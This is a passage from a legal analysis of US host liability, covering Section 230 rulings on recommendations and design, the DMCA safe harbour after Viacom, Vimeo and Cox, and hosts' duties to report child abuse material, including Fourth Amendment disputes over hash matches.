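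His second reason is that *Stratton Oakmont*, the ruling Congress wanted to overturn, had used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms only a year earlier. His third is that paragraph (c)(2) says no provider "shall be held liable", while (c)(1) says only that none shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker". If Congress had wanted to abolish every kind of liability for users' posts, it could have used the broader phrase in both places. *Zeran* does not directly address that contrast, though its point that defamation always requires publication explains why Congress might have thought the narrower phrase sufficient.

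Several replies concerned the occasion for Thomas's statement more than its argument. He was commenting on the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a dispute between two makers of filtering software. TechFreedom's *Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary* pointed out that this dispute depended on the little-used provision about filtering tools. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed Section 230 cases for decades, complained in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement* that Thomas had written without hearing arguments from either side on the questions he raised. Goldman also accused him of confusing distributors, such as bookshops that choose their stock, with conduits, such as telephone companies that carry whatever they are given.

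According to Justia's *Justice Clarence Thomas Details the Potential Dangers of Granting Sweeping Immunity*, Thomas stressed that a narrower immunity would not by itself make hosts liable, but would only give plaintiffs "a chance to raise their claims in the first place". But it would make scanning records far more important. He describes distributors as liable if they knew "or constructively knew" that content was illegal, a broader test than the EU's on some readings. A lawyer for Ms Novak would ask for the network's logs and argue that a high score gave the network reason to know the content was illegal.

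### Claims about recommendations

Most courts still follow *Zeran*, so plaintiffs have looked for claims that do not depend on a host's knowledge of a post, such as claims over the host's own conduct.

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You Page, the feed of videos that TikTok selects for each user. The video encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. Nylah died after trying it. Her mother sued TikTok for negligence and for supplying a defective product, but a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

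In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), Judge Patty Shwartz revived the lawsuit for the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court. She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as its own expression under the First Amendment. She reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, it is not information "provided by another", and (c)(1) does not apply. Her reasoning did not require proof that TikTok knew about the particular video, though a claim under state law might still need evidence of what the company knew.

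Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations that did not depend on a user's specific request. If Nylah had found the video by searching, the court might have seen TikTok more as a repository of other people's content. She also acknowledged that other appeals courts had ruled differently before *Moody*. In *Force v. Facebook*, for example, the Second Circuit held that Facebook did not become the creator of users' content by using algorithms to arrange and display it.

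A serious difficulty with this reasoning is that the same material can be a host's expression and also come from someone else. An editor selects the letters a newspaper prints, but readers write them. *Moody* covered removing posts as well as ranking them, so if any such selection turned users' posts into the host's own speech, a service that screened its boards as Prodigy did might lose its immunity for doing so. Congress passed Section 230 to prevent that. Goldman (2024) criticized the opinion in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. Tom McBrien (2024), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought the claims should proceed, but his article *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* still criticized the court's reasoning.

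Judge Paul Matey, who sat on the same case, would have taken Thomas's approach. He wrote separately that TikTok was immune for merely hosting the videos, but not for continuing to distribute and recommend them once it knew that children were dying. Shwartz found it unnecessary to decide whether distributor liability survives. Matey's reading fits the wording of the statute better, but it would make liability depend on what the host knew again.

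### Claims about design

The Massachusetts attorney general sued Meta over how Instagram works rather than what its users post. The complaint describes about forty types of notification, endless feeds, videos that play automatically and posts that disappear after a day. It alleges that Meta used these features to exploit teenagers' vulnerability to compulsive use, and that it told the public Instagram was safe when its own studies showed otherwise.

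Meta argued that choosing how and when to show posts is a publisher's decision. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that defence in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* in April 2026. It held that a claim treats a host as a publisher only if it seeks to make the host liable for disseminating information to others and bases that liability on the information's content. The claim about the endless feed does not depend on content, because such a feed could keep a child awake whether it shows football or cookery. The claims about Meta's public statements concern the company's own words.

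This does not help Ms Novak, whose complaint is entirely about what a post says. Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts or perhaps eliminates it. "Eliminates" seems too strong, since ordinary libel claims against hosts have both elements. The Massachusetts court also endorsed *Zeran*'s concern that liability on notice would lead hosts to remove lawful posts. The Mass Law Blog describes an emerging distinction between claims about content, which Section 230 still bars, and claims about design, which it increasingly does not.

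That line is hard to apply to recommendation systems, because an algorithm may be dangerous only because of what it promotes. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm spread racist content. The court reasoned that the plaintiff could not show that the design was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another. The Third Circuit might well have let the same claim proceed.

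Design claims can nevertheless succeed at trial. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health, according to Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

Plaintiffs have had less success arguing that a failure to scan is a design defect. In *Amy v. Apple* (2025), people depicted in known child abuse images sued Apple for not using software that could have detected copies. According to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, a federal court in California rejected the claim, citing both Section 230 and problems with proving Apple's state of mind. The roundup also covers two disputes over Airbnb listings that show how much the wording of a duty can matter. A Nevada county required platforms to verify and monitor listings, and a court accepted Airbnb's objection under Section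 230. New Orleans instead barred Airbnb from taking a fee for booking an unlawful rental, and another court upheld the rule, even though Airbnb might have to check its listings to comply.

### Who has to go to trial

Section 230 protects a host less if it applies only after years of litigation. Thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction are now before one federal court in California. The judge dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others continue, and Meta tried to appeal immediately.

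In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A party in a federal case must normally wait for the final judgment before appealing, with a narrow exception for rights that would be lost by waiting, such as an official's right not to stand trial. Section 230 says "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed", and Meta argued that the first half of those words must protect hosts from being sued. The judges read the whole sentence as a rule that federal law overrides inconsistent state law, with some repetition for safety. In their view Section 230 is a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still apply after a trial.

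Four months earlier, the Massachusetts court had instead held that the same words give immunity from suit. It therefore let Meta appeal immediately, but Meta lost the appeal.

Hosts can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a claim at the start, and many succeed. But if the judge refuses, a host in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, will usually have to hand over internal documents before any higher court considers its defence. Those documents may include classifier scores and reports on how often the flags were right. The Ninth Circuit also repeated that Section 230 bars any claim based on a duty to monitor users' content, so these records do not create a duty to scan.

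### Moderating with AI

Prodigy's screening software helped make it a publisher in 1995. Under Section 230, checking posts with software does not have that effect. In *Gibralter v. DMS Flowers* (2025), another case in Goldman's roundup, the plaintiffs alleged that the flower platform Teleflora monitored and profited from its sellers' pages. The court held that doing so did not make Teleflora the creator of the pages' content. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a host does not lose its immunity by moderating with generative AI.

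The statute's wording supports that result, because its 1996 definitions include suppliers of software that can "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content" or "analyze" it. But the definitions do not cover everything a model might do. If the network's model published a note beside the post saying that Ms Novak had admitted the theft, the network would at least arguably have created that statement itself.

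### The Supreme Court and Congress

The Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 protects a host that knows a post is illegal. It took up the statute in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but resolved the case without interpreting it. The Court declined to hear *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* in 2024, over Justice Thomas's objection, and *M.P.* in 2025. Meta has since asked the Court for more time to seek review of the Massachusetts ruling.

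A bill that Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025 would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Repeal without a replacement would return libel claims to the common law that produced *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*, and courts would have to decide what an automated flag that nobody read proves about the host's knowledge.

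## Copyright notices in the United States: Viacom, Vimeo and Cox

Section 230 protects hosts from libel claims over users' posts, but it leaves intellectual property law intact. Suppose the post about Ms Novak includes a portrait she took herself. She can't make the network pay for hosting the accusation, but she owns the copyright in the portrait and can send the network a notice about it. If the network ignores the notice, it risks losing the protection of Section 512(c), the copyright safe harbour of 1998.

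### The terms of the safe harbour

FindLaw's *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc* reproduces the statute. A host owes no damages for infringing material that it stores for a user if it meets these conditions:

- It has no actual knowledge that the material infringes and knows of no facts "from which infringing activity is apparent" (red-flag knowledge), or it removes the material quickly once it has either.
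- It quickly removes material that a valid notice identifies.
- It does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts and apply it reasonably.

A valid notice identifies the work and the infringing copy, gives enough information to find the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised its use. Unlike a notice under the DSA, it does not have to show a diligent host that the material is illegal. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright Affirmative Defense Limitation on Liability*, a notification from someone who does not hold the copyright does not give the host actual knowledge. If a stranger recognised Ms Novak's portrait and reported it, the report would therefore not give the host actual knowledge.

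Section 512(m) adds that protection does not depend on a host "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". A host can stay protected without looking at any of the files it stores, if it deals properly with notices. The statute does not address how much knowledge a host gains by scanning them.

### Viacom: knowing which clip

Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in 2007 over tens of thousands of clips and asked for $1 billion. A jury could have found that YouTube's managers knew the site carried a great deal of unlicensed television. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that this general knowledge was not enough to disqualify YouTube from the statute's protection. The statute requires a host with knowledge of infringement to remove the material quickly, which it can do only if it knows which items to remove.

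In Viacom, the court held that both actual and red-flag knowledge must concern particular clips, as the Eleventh Circuit (2026) explained in a later case against YouTube. A red flag must therefore make it obvious to a reasonable person that a particular clip infringes copyright.

*Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, disagrees about red flags because the actual-knowledge clause refers to "the material", while the red-flag clause refers only to "infringing activity". Under this reading, a chief executive who knew of a news article describing the site as a den of piracy might already have seen a red flag. The Eleventh Circuit doubted this reading but did not need to settle the point. Nimmer's examples from the legislative history concern directories of pirate sites, and the statute requires removal of "the material" after either kind of knowledge. A video host with only a general warning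 would have to search everything and would never know whether it had removed enough. This objection is weaker for a host with a scanning log, because the host can at least use the log to decide where to start.

The Second Circuit also held that wilful blindness can amount to knowledge of specific infringements. Wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, according to a Supreme Court test from a patent case that Ochoa (2026) quotes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A host does not meet that test merely by declining to search its site, which Section 512(m) permits.

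YouTube could search its own site, and it gave some business partners tools for finding copies of their work. Other copyright owners argued that YouTube should lose its protection because it withheld these tools from them. The Second Circuit disagreed, because a host with no duty to monitor does not have to share its monitoring tools. But it sent the case back to the trial court, since internal emails might show that managers had known about particular clips in the lawsuit.

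On remand in 2013, Judge Louis Stanton again ruled for YouTube. Viacom could not show which of its clips YouTube's staff had known about, and argued that YouTube should have to prove that its staff had not known about them. Stanton put the burden of proof on Viacom. One internal YouTube report had listed well-known shows, including *South Park* and *The Daily Show*, that were still on the site. In his view, YouTube could at most have learned where to search from such evidence, and the law did not require it to search.

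Under the Viacom ruling, a host does not know about material merely because it could easily find it. YouTube, for example, could have searched its own site for "South Park" in seconds. An automated match is harder to dismiss on that ground because it identifies the exact file. The remaining dispute is whether the host also knows that the file infringes.

### Vimeo: seeing a video without knowing that it infringes

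Record companies sued Vimeo, a video host, over users' videos that contained their songs. According to Hall Approved's *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, the trial court gave weight to evidence that employees had viewed a video. It left for trial the question of whether Vimeo had red-flag knowledge of some of the remaining videos.

The Second Circuit held in 2016 that a host does not necessarily have red-flag knowledge just because an employee watched a video containing all or nearly all of a recognisable song. The employee might have watched only a few seconds, or been checking for nudity or a technical fault. An employee who recognised the song might not know whether the user had a licence, or whether the use was fair use, which does not require one. A host does not have to investigate facts that merely raise a suspicion of infringement.

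The record companies also complained that Vimeo checked videos for infringing pictures but not for infringing music. The court held that Vimeo's voluntary checks of pictures did not oblige it to check music as well.

The case returned to the Second Circuit in 2025, with evidence that Vimeo's staff had approved or promoted some of the videos. The companies lost again because they had not shown that the lack of permission would have been obvious to those employees. The court also found that Vimeo lacked the "right and ability to control" infringement, which requires more than the power to delete a video, such as substantial influence over what users do. Users remained free to post what they liked even though staff chose some videos for a Staff Picks page, and staff had intervened in only a tiny percentage of uploads.

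Only some of this reasoning applies to software that scans every video. Music-recognition software doesn't stop after five seconds, and it is designed to identify songs. But like an employee, it can't determine from the sound whether a couple licensed the song in their wedding video. That excuse is less convincing when an anonymous account posts a complete copy of a film that opened in cinemas yesterday, because the account is very unlikely to have a licence.

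### Content ID

YouTube computes a hash for every video users upload. A film studio that qualifies for Content ID supplies a reference file of its film, and the software compares videos with it. The studio decides in advance, for each region, whether to have matching videos removed, earn money from them or merely track them.

YouTube's other matching tools also depend on copyright owners. The Copyright Match Tool lists possible copies so that the owner can review them and send notices. Prevent Copies, which is open to everyone, blocks new uploads of a removed video if the person who reported it ticked a box. YouTube limits the two more powerful tools to users who can show that they need them and know how to use them, because misuse could disrupt lawful videos.

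Athos Overseas, which owns the rights to many classic Mexican and Latin American films, refused to use Content ID because it considered the required agreement "monopolistic and abusive". Instead, it paid a law firm to search YouTube by hand and send notices. YouTube removed the videos named in the notices, but Athos argued that each notice gave YouTube the hash of an infringing video, so YouTube immediately knew about every other copy that the hash would match.

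In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected Athos's argument. Athos had misunderstood the software, which does not search for other copies unless a copyright owner requests it. Even if it did, a match would not give YouTube actual knowledge of infringement, because the tools do not analyse whether a copy infringes. The uploader may be a licensee or the owner, or the use may be fair. A Content ID product manager testified that he did not think the system could determine potential infringement. Requiring YouTube to run the searches and analyse the results would make it seek out infringement, contrary to Section 512(m). The wilful blindness claim also failed, because the tools produced only lists of possible infringements.

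This is the closest American ruling on whether an unread match counts as knowledge, and copyright matches of this kind do not. But the court relied on the absence of "any kind of additional analysis" by the tools or by employees, and in a footnote it left open cases involving different technologies. A language model with access to a host's licensing records could supply some of that analysis, for example by reporting that an upload contains an entire film, adds no commentary and comes from an account with no licence on file. A court could reasonably find the infringement apparent from that report. Section 512(m) doesn't require a host to run such a model, so the host could avoid the problem by not running one.

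### Cox: a billion dollars for ignoring notices

Cox Communications sells internet access and stores none of the files in question. MarkMonitor, a company working for Sony and other record labels, used automated detection to find Cox connections sharing music over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy* reports that MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement in that time, or one for about every 5,100 notices. Cox's policy, as Ochoa recounts, allowed thirteen strikes and began with polite warnings, while the company cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills.

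Cox could not use the safe harbour, because an earlier ruling had found that it did not reasonably apply a policy against repeat infringers. A jury awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability, which requires a direct profit from infringement, because customers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing, and ordered a new trial on damages.

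On 25 March 2026 all nine justices of the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes what lower courts had previously required for contributory liability: knowledge of the infringement, together with inducing, causing or materially contributing to it. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, required an intention that customers use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

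- The company induced infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did when it marketed file-sharing software to former users of Napster, a service known for piracy.
- The company offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder failed that description in 1984, because people could also use it to watch a programme later.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses. Sony objected that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers were not liable for ignoring repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the safe harbour only creates defences, so failing to qualify for it does not make anyone liable.

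Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the two-part test too narrow. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what a company knew. In her view, Cox did not know enough, because the notices identified a connection but not the person using it. The infringer might be anyone in a household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, and some connections served whole universities or hospitals. A host that ignores a notice about a particular file knows much more than Cox did, so her approach would leave more room for a claim against it.

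Both opinions resemble *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which Thomas also wrote. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting it. They said the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that offering a service to the general public and failing to stop its misuse was not culpable participation in the attack. The companies' algorithms treated the group's posts like any others.

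Cox Communications (2025) relied on that reasoning in its final brief, and Sotomayor cited *Taamneh* for the rule that aiding requires an affirmative act done with the intention of helping. Thomas drew his two categories from the Court's copyright cases instead, but he made the same distinction between helping someone do wrong and failing to stop them. In *Taamneh*, the Court also observed that, by the plaintiffs' own account, the platforms carried most content without inspecting it. That is no longer true of large hosts, but scanning a post doesn't help its author, so this difference alone would probably not have changed the result.

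### What hosts still have to fear

Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She may be right about companies that only provide internet access. Ochoa argues that hosts should keep following the notice procedure because the safe harbour also protects them from claims that do not require knowledge or intent.

| Claim against a host | What the copyright owner must show |
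|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The host itself copied, displayed or distributed the work |
| Vicarious infringement | The host could control the infringement and profited directly from it |
| Contributory infringement before *Cox* | The host knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it |
| Contributory infringement after *Cox* | The host induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it |

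White & Case's *The Cox effect* notes that before *Cox*, courts generally allowed claims against a provider that knew of specific infringements and failed to take reasonable steps to remove them. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) says the new rule covers social media and content platforms as well as internet providers. Two rulings in *Lee v. SBS* support this reading. The plaintiff, who enforces music copyrights, complained that eBay did not keep other karaoke machines off its site after apparently removing the ones he reported. In July 2026 a federal court in California held that knowingly leaving listings up is not inducement, and that he had not alleged that eBay's service lacked substantial lawful uses. In August it dismissed his claim that YouTube had knowingly left infringing videos online. Goldman, in *eBay Defeats Contributory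 Copyright Claim*, cautions that the plaintiff had no lawyer, so larger copyright owners may mount a more serious challenge.

Another judge in the same federal district had already let a copyright case against Twitter proceed despite *Cox*. Michael Grecco, a photographer, said Twitter had ignored his notices about 111 photographs. Six days after the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox*, the judge allowed his claims for direct, vicarious and contributory infringement, except those over 38 photographs on which he had sued too late. She reasoned that leaving the pictures up after the notices could count as Twitter's own display of them. If a jury found that Twitter had wilfully infringed all of the other 73, statutory damages could reach about $11 million, at the maximum of $150,000 a work.

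Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) infers that a platform with an active compliance programme is safer than one that allegedly did nothing. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony*, Goldman (2026) finds the distinction unconvincing, since Cox had also received many notices. He thinks an appeals court could reverse the whole decision. His objection to the direct infringement theory seems right, because the theory brings back liability for knowledge and inaction under another name. In June a different California court rejected a similar argument in *Art Records v. YouTube*, holding that refusing takedown requests did not make YouTube a direct infringer.

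Rub (2026), in *The Cox Shock*, expects other courts to look for ways round *Cox*, as the judge in Grecco's case did. He thinks they will stretch direct and vicarious liability rather than let companies knowingly assist infringement without being liable. Vicarious liability has already helped one broadcaster keep a judgment against a host. DISH, an American broadcaster, sued Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company that advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting and allegedly disregarded more than 500 notices about pirate television streams. Virtual Systems did not respond to the lawsuit, and DISH won almost $42 million. Van der Sar, in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, reports that in autumn 2026 a federal judge refused to reopen the judgment, partly because *Cox* had not changed the law on vicarious liability.

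Scanning could become relevant again in vicarious liability claims, even if the host never looks at a flag. In a 2001 case against Napster, the Ninth Circuit held that a service may be vicariously liable if it fails to use its ability to patrol its system. Detection software is evidence of that ability, but the court in *Lee* held that eBay's power to remove listings did not prove that it could stop its sellers from infringing. A copyright owner would also have to prove direct profit, which may be easier against a host that earns advertising revenue from each view than it was against Cox. The risk is lower for a host within the safe harbour, because *Vimeo* and *Athos* require more than the power to remove a file to establish control.

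## Child sexual abuse material: a duty to report but not to search

Like US copyright law, the law on child sexual abuse material does not require a host to search what it stores. But a host that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police.

### What Section 2258A requires

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a host to report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence. In *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) read "apparent" to cover both pictures that obviously show abuse and pictures that only seem to, so a host can't wait until it is certain before reporting.

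Under the U.S. Code, a host with at least 100 million monthly users that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure and up to $1 million for later ones. In 2022 the maximum for a first failure was $150,000. Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a host to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan for" offences.

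A host that scans takes on duties that a host that doesn't scan avoids. In 2023 Meta filed more than 30.6 million reports, Google 1.47 million and Apple 267, according to a complaint described in *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. The companies run different services, so the figures don't show how much abuse material each one stores. They probably reflect how hard each company looks more than how much it has. Meta could have been fined for knowingly ignoring any of the material it reported, while Apple had no duty to report pictures it never found.

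Hosts have other reasons to scan. Thacker notes that users would probably leave Google's services if the services became known as a safe haven for abuse images. A related statute also protects hosts from most legal claims over their reports.

The statute doesn't specify whether a hash match gives a host actual knowledge if no employee opens the file. Google sometimes reports matching files without opening them, and Thacker described it as doing so "as required by federal law". Nobody in her case disputed the point, so her remark settles little, but it makes sense for images on Google's list because a Google reviewer has already examined the original picture and decided that it shows abuse. When a suspicious file matches nothing on the list, an employee looks at it before Google reports it. A classifier's flag on a new picture would be much weaker evidence of knowledge, because no person has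 judged that picture.

### Doe v. Twitter

Two boys, who sued as John Doe 1 and John Doe 2, had sent pictures of themselves on Snapchat to a trafficker in abuse images, who blackmailed them into sending more. The pictures later appeared on Twitter in a compilation video. After learning of the video, Twitter took nine days to remove and report it, by which time it had more than 167,000 views, according to The Law Reporters' *Elon Musk’s X must Face Claim of Negligence over Child Abuse Images*.

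The boys alleged that Twitter answered a complaint by saying it had "reviewed the content", but left the video up. They said it acted only after a federal agent demanded the video's removal on 30 January 2020. They also complained that users had to find a special form to report child abuse because the ordinary reporting tool did not cover it, according to PPC Land's *federal court allows child exploitation case against x to proceed*.

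In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit let part of the case go ahead but rejected the boys' claim that Twitter knowingly benefited from sex trafficking. They had argued that Twitter earned advertising revenue from all its posts and knew what this one contained. Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* quotes the court's objection that advertising across a whole site does not show the necessary link between helping a trafficking venture and profiting from it.

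Two other theories survived Section 230. One was that Twitter was negligent because it did not promptly report the video to NCMEC. The other was that its reporting system was defective because it made abuse so difficult to report.

Judge Forrest (2025), in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.*, relied on actual knowledge to separate the first theory from claims that treat a host as a publisher. The boys said Twitter had to tell NCMEC about this video once it had reviewed it and knew what it showed. They were not asking Twitter to "scour its platform" for illegal videos, or even to review the ones people reported. Twitter could have made the report to NCMEC without changing anything on its site.

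This claim therefore depends on what the host knew, which makes no difference to a libel claim under *Zeran*. Twitter's message that it had "reviewed the content" was valuable evidence for the boys. If nobody at Twitter had opened their complaint, its knowledge would have been harder to prove, so a host has some reason to leave complaints unread. The claim about the reporting system limits this advantage, because a host that avoids knowledge by making its reporting form hard to find still risks liability.

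The boys may still struggle to prove what harm the delay caused them. Section 2258A requires the host to report the material but does not itself require the host to remove it, so Twitter could argue that a prompt report would not have prevented most of the 167,000 views.

The boys have also asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue in their *Reply Brief* (2026), filed in April, that Twitter knew it possessed child pornography and chose to distribute it and profit from it. That is close to Justice Thomas's position that Section 230 does not protect a knowing distributor.

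### Apple and the scanner it did not use

Apple's case raises the opposite problem, because the company chose not to check whether its users were storing abuse images. In 2021 it announced a plan to compare photographs bound for iCloud, its online storage service, with hashes of known abuse images, using its own matching software, NeuralHash, instead of PhotoDNA, which other companies already used. It then abandoned the plan and offered end-to-end encryption for iCloud, which lets only the user, and not Apple, read the encrypted files.

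Two victims, suing as Amy and Jessica on behalf of a proposed class, said that Apple's failure to use any such tool was a design defect. Their claim is close to the strongest possible argument for holding a host liable for what it could have detected. The pictures were already known, software could recognise them without a new judgment about whether they were illegal, and Apple had shown that it could build that software. The plaintiffs also had internal text messages suggesting that Apple knew people were likely to use its products to distribute abuse images.

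A federal court in California had already rejected an earlier version of the complaint. In July 2026 Judge Wise dismissed the third amended version too. She held that Section 230 barred the claims because Apple could avoid liability only by checking what its users had stored, which is a publisher's work. Apple's general knowledge that abuse images were on iCloud did not change her conclusion. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the ruling at length.

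The plaintiffs relied on the *Twitter* ruling, but Wise distinguished it because Twitter could have repaired its reporting form without looking at any posts, while Apple could not detect abuse images without a tool that examines files. Apple also had not broken its duty to report, since it had never identified the images.

Wise was plainly unhappy with the result. She wrote that victims were "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape", and that if lawmakers want companies to scan, they must pass a law requiring it. Goldman agrees with the outcome but thinks she gave too little weight to encryption. He argues that forcing Apple to inspect private files would also give criminals and governments a new way to access them. He expects the dispute to move to the Ninth Circuit, where he considers the outcome unpredictable.

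West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, brought a similar case in February 2026. The state says that Apple designed iCloud negligently, that the service is a defective product and a public nuisance, and that Apple misled consumers about its efforts to detect abuse images. It points to the abandoned scanner, the encryption and the lack of a built-in way to report abuse in Apple's own apps. It also quotes an internal message describing Apple as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". McCuskey calls the failure to use available detection technology "a choice" rather than "a passive oversight".

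As in the Massachusetts case against Meta, the claims about the company's own statements may have a better chance than the rest. The design claims look much like the ones Wise dismissed.

Apple argues in its defence, quoted by Legal Newsline, that the state is in effect demanding that it search its users' files, and that this conflicts with federal law and the Fourth Amendment. The argument from Section 2258A is weaker than it looks, because subsection (f) provides only that "nothing in this section" requires a host to scan, which does not obviously stop another law from requiring it. Section 230 may be a better defence because it overrides inconsistent state laws.

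No court has yet decided whether West Virginia's claims are sound. Apple moved the case to federal court, arguing that its reports to NCMEC meant it was acting under a federal officer. In *State of West Virginia v. Apple, Inc* (2026), decided in July, the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia rejected that argument and sent the case back to a state court in Mason County. Judge Robert Chambers reasoned that a company that obeys a reporting law is no more a federal agent than a cigarette maker that follows federal testing rules. He added that Congress had avoided delegating any government power to hosts by not requiring them to search. Apple has filed a notice of appeal.

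### Why compulsory scanning might backfire

Wise's suggestion that lawmakers require scanning raises a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means the police need a warrant. It does not apply to a private company acting on its own initiative, so Google can scan a customer's files without a warrant and hand over what it finds.

But a private party that searches as the government's agent must follow the same rules as the government. Suppose a law required every cloud storage host to scan for abuse images, and a scan led the police to a man with thousands of them. His lawyer would argue that the host had searched his files on the government's orders without a warrant. If a judge agreed, the man might be able to keep the images out of his trial, along with any evidence the police found because of them, so the law could make some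 offenders harder to convict.

Nobody knows how far this argument would succeed, because US law doesn't oblige hosts to scan. A court might find that a compulsory scan was reasonable without a warrant, or admit the evidence for some other reason. Liability for failing to scan would raise a similar problem less directly, since a large enough damages award can compel a company almost as effectively as a statute. Chambers's ruling applies only to the present system, in which hosts choose whether to scan.

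Apple's two arguments in West Virginia are also in slight tension. It told the federal court that reporting abuse images helps the government do its work, but any host that wants its scans to remain private searches would prefer to stay independent of the government.

### Opening a file that nobody at the host has viewed

Even when a host scans voluntarily, the police may need a warrant to open what it sends them. The rule comes from two Supreme Court cases about parcels. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received films by mistake, read the explicit labels on their boxes, and called the FBI. The agents needed a warrant to project the films because nobody had watched them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company found bags of white powder in a damaged package. An agent could reopen the package without a warrant because it was virtually certain that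 the employees had already seen everything important inside.

A hash match fits neither case neatly. The host has examined the customer's file with software, but no person has looked at that copy.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the first of these cases, AOL's software had matched one of an email's four attachments. NCMEC, which the court treated as bound by the Fourth Amendment, opened the email and all four attachments. Judge Neil Gorsuch, then on the Tenth Circuit, held that this went further than AOL's search, because the email and the other three attachments might have contained private, lawful material. He did not have to decide the hardest question, whether the result would have been the same if NCMEC had opened only the attachment that matched.

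Appeals courts that have since faced that situation are evenly split. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in a ruling of July 2026 allowed the police to open a matched file without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit in *Wilson* (2021), the Second in *Maher* (2024) and the Fourth in *Lowers* (2026) did not.

*Reddick* and *Miller* relied on the accuracy of hash matching. If a file is almost certainly a copy of a picture that someone at the host has already identified as abuse, an officer who opens it learns nothing important. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) took the same view of a file Google had found in a Gmail account. He wrote that Google had used a computer to save one person "the trouble of having to confirm" what another had already concluded. He also thought software was less likely than a person to confuse two similar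 pictures.

The courts on the other side compare a digital file to a sealed envelope. In *Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit stressed how much investigators learned by looking at the images, including details about the victim and the acts that were missing from Google's report. The Second Circuit similarly found in *United States v. Maher* that officers learned more from viewing the picture than from its hash value. These judges liken a hash to the labels on the film boxes in *Walter*. They add that privacy rights are personal, so a Google employee's viewing of a stranger's copy of a picture does not remove the defendant's privacy rights in the copy in the defendant's own account.

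Newsom's argument about labels is the stronger one, because anyone can put a misleading label on a box, whereas a program computes a hash from the file's contents. His answer on personal rights is less complete. A match shows that the defendant has the same picture, but a strong reason to believe that an envelope contains something illegal is normally grounds for getting a warrant, not for searching without one.

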